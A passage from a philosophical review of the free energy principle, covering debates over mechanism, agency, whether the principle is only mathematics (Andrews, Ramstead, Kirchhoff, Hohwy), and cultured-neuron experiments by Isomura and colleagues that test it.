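Mechanists can object that predictive coding is only one of several algorithms that would minimise free energy, and that experimenters may find it hard to tell them apart. They can also object that the evidence for predictive coding is inconclusive. Colombo and Wright cite a 2017 review by Laurence Aitchison and Máté Lengyel, who found that the experiments did not rule out Bayesian inference with a different neural code. Friston, however, said in the ALIUS interview a year later that predictive coding had no serious alternative. A third objection is that bacteria, plants and social networks have no cortical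 hierarchy. Finally, mechanists can argue that even if predictive coding were well confirmed and completely general, it would provide the explanation, not the principle.

A free energy theorist can weaken the complaint about bacteria by proposing one mechanism for brains and another for bacteria. But this strengthens the last answer, because if each kind of organism needs its own mechanism, and that mechanism explains how the organism survives, it is unclear what remains for the principle to explain.

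### Explanation without mechanisms

A defender of the principle might reject the mechanists' standard. Ornithologists can explain why a bird lays four eggs without describing its ovaries, by showing that fewer chicks would survive if it laid five. Colombo and Wright suggest that free energy theorists could present their principle as an optimality principle of this sort. They cite Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that some good models in neuroscience explain why a neural system should behave as it does while leaving out its biophysics.

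Chirimuuta's argument shows that biologists can explain some things without mechanisms. But the explanation of the four eggs works because someone can count surviving chicks and find that the best number is five. A free energy explanation can be proven wrong in the same way only if the theorist fixes the generative model in advance, because otherwise whatever the animal usually does will turn out to be optimal.

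In *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, Piekarski instead tries to fit the principle into mechanistic explanation. He builds on work by William Bechtel and colleagues, who hold that an account of a mechanism should include the energy that drives it and the constraints that direct this energy. For example, the cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it makes the expanding steam push the piston instead of escaping in every direction. Piekarski argues that variational free energy constrains the mechanisms of predictive processing, the family of brain theories that includes predictive coding.

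He has to answer Daniel Williams, who wrote in 2021 that the claim that the principle substantially constrains theories of the brain "rests on a fallacy of equivocation". We can read the principle as a redescription of a system's persistence, or as a causal claim about how the system persists. The redescription may hold for everything that persists, but it doesn't tell us how brains work. The causal claim would tell us something about brains, but it might be false of many things that persist, such as the woodlice that merely slow down in the shade. Supporters equivocate if they take the universality from one reading and the consequences for neuroscience from the other.

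Piekarski's proposal avoids part of this problem because he applies it only to systems that have generative models. But Bechtel's constraints direct physical energy, as a cylinder directs steam, and a statistic such as variational free energy cannot exert a force on anything. Piekarski rejects Friston's argument that variational and thermodynamic free energy coincide, and relies instead on evidence about neural computation and the thermodynamics of information. If brains turn out to be organised around such a link between information and energy, that will be a discovery about brains that need not hold for rocks or cells.

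Colombo and Wright end as pluralists. They think that free energy theorists, organicists and mechanists have different aims, and that each group may do best by pursuing its own with its own tools, even though their assumptions conflict. They welcome the principle as an attempt to derive general patterns in living things from physics, but they warn against drawing conclusions about the nature of life or mind from a model's idealisations. The difference in aims is a good reason not to dismiss the principle for failing to describe mechanisms. But free energy theorists still have to achieve their own aim, and pluralism alone doesn't establish whether they have explained any general pattern that biologists could not explain before.

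### A minimal kind of agent

Supporters often describe the principle as an account of agency. An agent in this sense can be very simple, since anything that meets the principle's conditions and acts on its surroundings qualifies. In the ALIUS interview, Friston even said that any system minimising variational free energy is conscious to a greater or lesser extent, because he equates consciousness with inference.

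Colombo and Wright discuss an equally modest notion of inference, proposed by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues. On this proposal, one system "infers" the hidden cause of its input when it reliably varies with that cause despite noise. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam would qualify, since they fall into step. Colombo and Wright reply that this is a different concept under the same name, not a minimal sense of inference. Anyone may define a technical term, but inferring in the way a clock does doesn't imply having beliefs, plans or reasons.

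In *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about agency. They say that Friston and his co-authors use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, although a system driven by its own internal dynamics may be unable to plan for a goal that it represents. Friston draws such a distinction elsewhere. When the ALIUS interviewers asked whether an ant colony could be a self, he answered that one would need evidence that the colony models the outcomes of alternative courses of action and selects between them. That evidence would have to come from studying ants, because the colony's persistence alone doesn't show that it does this.

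### Byrnes and Leventov

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, criticized the principle in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), posted on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He accepts that the cortex may predict its inputs and learn from its errors, since that is a substantive hypothesis, but he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that because the principle is a tautology, anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, so he never needs to think about it.

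Byrnes recognizes that a tautology can be useful. Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries, is a piece of mathematics that no experiment could refute, but physicists who tried to do without it would keep having to prove it again. By contrast, Byrnes says that every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without free energy.

Byrnes's best example is a thermostat. One can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Two thermostats could also share one heater, with one set to 18 degrees and the other to 20. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, an engineer sees at once that it will run below 18 degrees. If either thermostat can switch it on, it will run below 20. Someone who thinks of the system as predicting its own temperature must first work out what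 the combined system predicts, probably by reasoning like the engineer. Byrnes adds that calling this "prediction" obscures the difference between a thermostat and a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov agrees that engineers should use control theory for systems they have designed, but doubts that it is enough for brains or trained neural networks. He argues that the principle is valuable because it provides general concepts for discussing agents however they are built, including future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He also prefers active inference to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward, because active inference is more general and includes a form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case.

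Greater generality isn't evidence, however. If an animal's behaviour fits reinforcement learning, it will also fit any broader framework that contains reinforcement learning, and the extra breadth explains nothing more. Leventov needs a case where the concepts helped someone discover something. He offers DishBrain, an experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues grew neurons on an electrode array and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. The researchers used an idea from active inference, giving the neurons unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball, and reported learning within five minutes. One reader of Leventov's reply thought the improvement looked very slight and said he couldn't tell whether the neurons might be doing reinforcement learning after all. If the effect is real, it meets Byrnes' demand for a useful idea, though the idea came from a hypothesis about what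 neurons avoid.

Leventov's most important concession is that the principle is not in itself a theory of agency. In the path-based version of the principle, a system's internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside over the same period, but an agent that plans needs beliefs about the future. Leventov considers active inference a theory of agency, but one that is only inspired by the principle. He and Byrnes are closer on this than the tone of their posts suggests.

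### Reactive and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Computation* in 2025) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour in an attempt to say what more an agent needs. Reactive behaviour, like that of a reflex or a thermostat, involves no anticipation of what an action will lead to. Sentient behaviour, in the paper's technical sense, depends on predicting the sensory consequences of actions. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. The paper suggests that insects might be capable of sentient behaviour and mammals of intentional behaviour.

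In the mathematics, a sentient agent gives each possible action u a score G, the expected free energy:

G = KL(Q(o|u) || P(o|c)) + ambiguity.

Q(o|u) is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts if it takes action u, and P(o|c) is the distribution it prefers. The ambiguity term is large when the outcomes would reveal little about the hidden state of the world. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−G). An intentional agent uses e^(−G−H) instead, where H is a penalty for actions that make no progress towards the goal. To find H, the agent works backwards from the goal, listing the states from which it could reach the goal in one step, then in two, and so on.

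Suppose, with invented numbers, that a left turn in a maze has a G of 1 and a right turn has a G of 2. A sentient agent goes left 73% of the time. If the left turn leads to a dead end, which adds a penalty of 5, an intentional agent goes left only 2% of the time. In simulations of Pong, Friston and colleagues found that the agent without a goal failed when they made the game harder, and that planning backwards restored its performance. They also applied the method to a maze and to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. These simulations show that the method works, but they don't show that any insect lacks H or that any mammal has it.

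The formula also helps with another of Byrnes' objections, that people can want something without expecting it. Although active inference treats preferences as prior beliefs, the formula has one distribution for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers, so someone can want to win a lottery and predict losing. The general principle doesn't separate the two. It starts from the conditions a system is usually in, and by that measure a person with chronic pain would prefer to be in pain.

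Few of the interesting claims about agents therefore come from the principle itself:

| Claim about a system | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| It tends towards the states it is usually in | The principle's steady-state version |
| One can read its inside as tracking its outside | The principle, if its conditions hold |
| It predicts the results of its actions | An added model of future outcomes |
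| It prefers some outcomes to others | An added distribution of preferred outcomes |
| It works towards a distant goal | Added goal states and backward planning |

A woodlouse that slows down in the shade is reactive. One that compares the likely results of several routes is sentient in the technical sense, and one that plans its way back to a particular log is intentional. All three could spend 90% of their time in the shade, so we can't tell them apart by that figure alone.

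Active inference can also fail as a theory of minds because of the added assumptions. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that the theory has not explained how an agent picks out what is relevant to its situation. A cook who smells burning checks the oven and ignores the number of tiles on the wall. A modeller can reproduce this behaviour by leaving the tiles out of the generative model, but then the modeller has decided what is relevant, and the cook's ability to do so remains unexplained.

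## Is the principle only mathematics, and what do experiments test?

If modellers have to add assumptions to learn much about agents from the free energy principle, the principle may have no content of its own. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, accepts this but denies that it is a criticism. On this view, the principle is mathematics, and people who ask whether experiments support it misunderstand what kind of thing it is.

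### Structure and construal

Andrews starts from the philosopher Michael Weisberg's account of scientific models, which divides a model into a structure and a construal. The structure is the bare mathematics, and the construal is the interpretation that links it to something in the world. Andrews' example is the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − ky

Without the other, x grows and y shrinks, while encounters between the two reduce x and increase y. Andrews traces the equations to Alfred Lotka, who in 1910 was modelling chemical reactions that speed themselves up, with x and y as the concentrations of chemicals.

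The biologist Umberto d'Ancona later found that when fishing almost stopped in the Adriatic during the First World War, predatory fish became more common and their prey became rarer. After the war the prey recovered. Vito Volterra explained this in 1926 with formally equivalent equations, in which x is the number of prey and y the number of predators.

Suppose that boats remove both kinds of fish at a rate f. The prey's growth rate falls to a − f and the predators' death rate rises to k + f. Averaged over the populations' cycles, the number of prey, x, is then (k + f)/c and the number of predators, y, is (a − f)/b. With the invented values a = 0.6, b = 0.02, c = 0.01, k = 0.4 and f = 0.2, there are on average 60 prey and 20 predators. If fishing stops, the averages change to 40 prey and 30 predators, the same direction of change that d'Ancona saw.

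If the fish had done the opposite, biologists would have had reason to reject Volterra's model of the Adriatic, but chemists could have gone on using the same equations. Andrews proposes that we treat the free energy principle the same way, using the name for the mathematical structure and not for the models people build from it. Those models cover cortical neurons, whole organisms, growing tissue and societies. Some imply that brains represent the world and others that they don't, and both dualists and materialists have used them. A single theory that implied all of this would contradict itself. Andrews concludes that the principle is "an empty formalism" and that only the models can make predictions.

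However, the free energy principle implies less on its own than the Lotka–Volterra equations do, and in this respect it is more like calculus. Once someone decides that x is prey and y is predators, the Lotka–Volterra equations imply that less fishing means more predators, whatever the values of the constants. Deciding that the internal states are a brain and the external states its surroundings doesn't imply anything so definite until a modeller also supplies a generative model.

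### From physical energy to statistics

Andrews also uses the history of the mathematics to explain why people take it for a description of nature. In physics, Helmholtz free energy is a system's average energy minus its temperature times its entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. Physicists often can't calculate this free energy exactly. In lectures published in 1972, Richard Feynman estimated it using a simpler imaginary system, which he adjusted until the estimate was as low as possible. The estimate is never below the true value, so the lowest estimate is the closest. The imaginary system was a device for calculating, but the free energy was still a physical quantity that could be stated in joules.

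Edwin Jaynes showed in 1957 that the mathematics of statistical physics could describe someone's knowledge of a system instead of the system itself. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp adapted free energy minimisation to neural networks. On Andrews' account, this is when the term stopped referring to a physical quantity. The "energy" of a hidden state became the negative logarithm of its joint probability with the observation. In the thermometer example, the posterior has an average energy of 1.946 and an entropy of 0.637. The free energy in the table is the difference, 1.309, which has no physical units. Friston then combined this statistical method with equations for how a system's probabilities change over time, and with Markov blankets, which Judea Pearl had developed for reasoning about networks of variables.

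Andrews defines reification as mistaking a feature of a model for a feature of the world, and thinks that words such as "energy" and "steady state" encourage this mistake. Statisticians also speak of raising a model's "temperature" to help it move away from a poor solution, although no physical temperature changes.

The history shows that variational free energy need not be physical, but it doesn't show that claims about minimising free energy are empty. Volterra's equations also came from another science, and his claims about fish were empirical. Andrews' conclusion depends more on the proposal to reserve the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics. This is sensible, but Friston and his colleagues have often used the name more broadly.

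### Can the principle be true?

Colombo and Wright considered whether the principle might be only a modeller's tool, but Andrews complains that they never took the idea seriously. Colombo and Wright "assume that the probabilities involved in FEP aren't simply modelers' tools", pointing out that Friston seems to treat these probabilities as objective, and they deny that he could mean that the principle cannot be true or false. Andrews thinks this assumes what they need to show.

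Both sides are partly right. The Lotka–Volterra equations are neither true nor false until someone says what x and y are. But it is provably true that if any quantities obey the equations with fishing included, they will have the averages given above. Free energy theorists usually state their principle as a conditional of this sort, and Biehl and colleagues showed that one version of it was false. The principle can therefore be true or false, as Colombo and Wright say. Andrews' argument supports the weaker conclusion that the principle has no empirical content.

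Treating the principle as only mathematics would require its defenders to give up important claims. In 2018 Maxwell Ramstead, Paul Badcock and Friston wrote that the principle "explains, from first principles" how living systems resist decay. Andrews calls such claims misguided, arguing that only a model with a construal can explain anything. They also wrote that systems are alive if and only if their active inference entails a generative model. Andrews replies that anyone who describes a system with this mathematics has already assumed that it has a generative model, so we learn nothing about life by finding one.

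If a wrong model of the cortex is not evidence against the free energy principle, a correct one is not evidence for it. Defenders can still praise the principle as a useful tool, as scientists praise Jaynes' methods, but then they have to show what people have done with it. Andrews does not exempt the principle from this requirement, and wants philosophers to assess the models one at a time.

### Maps of maps

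Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, and separately Thomas van Es, have accused free energy theorists of confusing the map with the territory by describing a cell with a statistical model and then concluding that the cell has a statistical model of its surroundings. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that this accusation is itself a fallacy.

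Ramstead and colleagues argue that a scientist's map may depict something that itself behaves like a map. That is true, but the critics doubted that the cell contains anything like a map. Ramstead and colleagues respond with a weaker claim, that the cell need not literally perform inference as long as its internal states vary with the outside in a way that makes them usable as estimates. The two pendulum clocks on a beam would also meet this condition.

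They also argue, more ambitiously, that the free energy principle is mathematically equivalent to Jaynes' principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out probabilities consistent with what we know. They conclude that the free energy principle provides the optimal model of any physical system, given what we know about that system.

Probabilities can be "optimal" given what we know and still be wrong. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5. Maximum entropy then gives a six a probability of about 0.35 and a one about 0.05. If the die is loaded so that it lands only on four or five, equally often, these probabilities are badly wrong even though our reasoning was faultless. Ramstead and colleagues accept this, writing that the choice of generative model "does most of the heavy lifting" for particular systems.

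Ramstead and colleagues cite Andrews in support of the view that trying to falsify the principle is a category error, but they disagree with Andrews about its importance. Andrews considers it one modelling tool, not a law or principle of physics. Ramstead and colleagues call it a core principle of physical science that sets absolute constraints on what can count as a model of a physical process. The principle's equivalence with maximum entropy doesn't establish this stronger claim, because a scientist may model a die by examining its weights without maximising any entropy.

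### Approximate truth

Van Es is an instrumentalist about the principle. He thinks its models are useful for describing organisms, but that organisms do not contain or use the models. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, defend scientific realism, the view that science can reasonably aim at true or approximately true descriptions of the world. They accuse instrumentalists of concluding that a model must be only a tool if it is not literally true. Physicists use frictionless planes to learn about real slopes, and variational free energy could be the same kind of idealisation. Likewise, human body temperature never settles exactly, but a model in which it keeps returning to about 36.5 degrees may still be roughly right.

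Kirchhoff and colleagues accept the division into structure and construal, but they think Andrews is wrong to leave the principle without a construal. A general model of sexual reproduction is about reproduction even though it isn't about wombats in particular. In their view the principle is likewise about self-organisation in general, and only its process theories have specific targets.

Kirchhoff and colleagues are right that idealised models can be approximately true, but a realist also has to say in what respects a model resembles its target, and how poor a resemblance would make it false. One of their examples, the Carnot engine, meets this requirement. It is an imaginary engine without losses, and the theory implies that no engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half its heat into work. Engineers can measure how far a real engine falls short, and one that did better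 would refute the theory. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that organisms resemble free energy models in that both keep to a limited range of states. The principle already assumes this, so it can hardly be evidence that the principle is approximately true.

### Hohwy's reason for believing it

Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, argues against scientists who would rather suspend belief in the principle and work only on process theories. He agrees that no experiment bears on the principle, which he considers an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. One can still criticise it by finding a fault in the mathematics or rejecting the analysis of existence. In 2015 he likened the principle to natural selection, but he no longer does, because evidence could have refuted natural selection.

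Hohwy's reason for believing the principle comes from an old problem about error. Suppose an animal that has always reacted in a certain way to dogs one day reacts in that way to a sheep. We want to say that it has made a mistake, but its behaviour is equally consistent with its having sorted things into "dog-or-sheep" all along, in which case it is right. Hohwy thinks the free energy principle supplies a standard of error that doesn't require a teacher to label the examples. On this standard, the animal is in error as long as its belief q differs from the posterior that exact Bayesian inference would give, and q approaches that posterior as free energy falls. He therefore recommends the principle as a guide for choosing process theories, while allowing that some other principle might do this as well.

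Hohwy, who wrote before Andrews, thinks that the principle has conceptual content and gives a reason to believe it, whereas Andrews finds nothing in it to believe.

Hohwy's solution needs a q that can be wrong, but Friston stipulates that q is the correct distribution, so the animal cannot be wrong about the sheep. If we drop the stipulation, Hohwy may have a good reason to look for process theories of this kind, but only experiments can show whether a given animal's beliefs approach the correct ones.

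### An experiment with cultured neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, reported a test of the principle in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew about half a million cortical cells from rat embryos in each dish, over a grid of 64 electrodes, and used 32 of the electrodes to stimulate the cells.

Two hidden sources, each a sequence of "on" and "off" in a computer, determined the stimulation. Each second, each of 16 electrodes had a 75% chance of copying source 1 and a 25% chance of copying source 2. For the other 16 electrodes, these probabilities were reversed. An electrode delivered a pulse when the source it copied was on. To respond to one source alone, the neurons had to separate the mixed signals. Each session consisted of 256 seconds of stimulation and 244 seconds of rest, and the team ran 100 sessions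 over about 14 hours.

Many neurons came to respond mainly to one source. The team then compared the cultures with a simulated network, in which a neuron's readiness to fire plays the part of a prior belief that a source is on. Drugs that change this readiness should therefore act like a mistaken prior:

| Treatment | Experiments | Prior in the simulation | Specialisation of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
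| None | 30, in 21 cultures | 0.5 (correct) | Clear |
| Bicuculline, which blocks inhibition | 6 | 0.8 | Reduced |
| Diazepam, which strengthens inhibition | 7 | 0.2 | Reduced |
| APV, which blocks a receptor involved in learning | 9 | Not simulated | Reduced |

The drug results fit the simulation, but they would also fit any theory on which neurons learn best at normal levels of excitability.

Predicting learning was a harder test. Isomura and colleagues fitted the simulated network to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict sessions 11 to 100 without further data. They report that the model predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%. This figure is the squared error divided by the squared strengths, so the typical error could be as much as a fifth of the typical strength.

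This is better evidence than the group had before. Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, called their results "entirely consistent" with the principle, and Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, again asked whether the neurons' responses were consistent with it. Consistency is easy to achieve. The 2023 team write that the principle "can arguably describe any observed biological data by its construction", and that they made forecasts for this reason.

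The forecasts also have weaknesses. Most of the undrugged recordings came from the 2015 study, so the team already had much of the data they were predicting. They sorted electrodes by preferred source using averages over all 100 sessions, which makes it less surprising that each group developed the predicted preference. Every session repeated the same sequence of stimuli, so the neurons never had to unmix a new one. The team calculated the strengths of the connections from the responses, using the same model that made the forecasts, rather than measuring them directly.

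### What a failure would have meant

If the forecast had been badly wrong, the failure would have counted against the model but not against the principle. The model assumes a single layer of neurons, firing thresholds that barely drift, and beliefs about the sources that are independent of beliefs about how they mix, and any of these assumptions could have caused the error. Isomura and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that any network that minimises a cost function can be described as performing Bayesian inference under some generative model. If the neurons had followed a different learning rule with its own cost function, the team could have looked for a different generative model to match.

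The experiment did test one fairly general idea, that the neurons' firing and the changes in their connections both reduce the same cost function. From this assumption and the way the neurons fired, the team derived a learning rule that could have been wrong. The rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together and keeps the strengths within bounds. In this network, however, the cost function is the same quantity as variational free energy, and someone who had never heard of free energy could have used the same rule to make the same prediction. The principle's contribution was to suggest the rule. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. That claim is about cultured neurons, and it could be true whatever the status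 of the general principle.

A later experiment has the same limits. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, also trained cultured neurons to infer hidden sources. Over repeated stimulation, variational free energy fell, while the accuracy of the inference and Bayesian surprise (the distance between prior and posterior beliefs) both rose. Bayesian surprise is the complexity term in the thermometer formula, so free energy can fall while Bayesian surprise rises only if inaccuracy falls by more. The neurons were evidently learning, but a failure to learn would have contradicted only the claim that these cultures learn in this way.

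Researchers have already had to deal with models that fit badly. Predictive coding models usually assume Gaussian distributions. In *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, Kataoka and Doya (2026) point out that such models miss several properties of real neurons and even allow negative firing rates, which are biologically implausible. They replaced the Gaussian assumption with a broader family of distributions, recovered the missing properties, and kept the free energy principle. This was a reasonable way to improve a model. They say the result enriches the principle's explanatory power, but the principle was equally compatible with the model they replaced.
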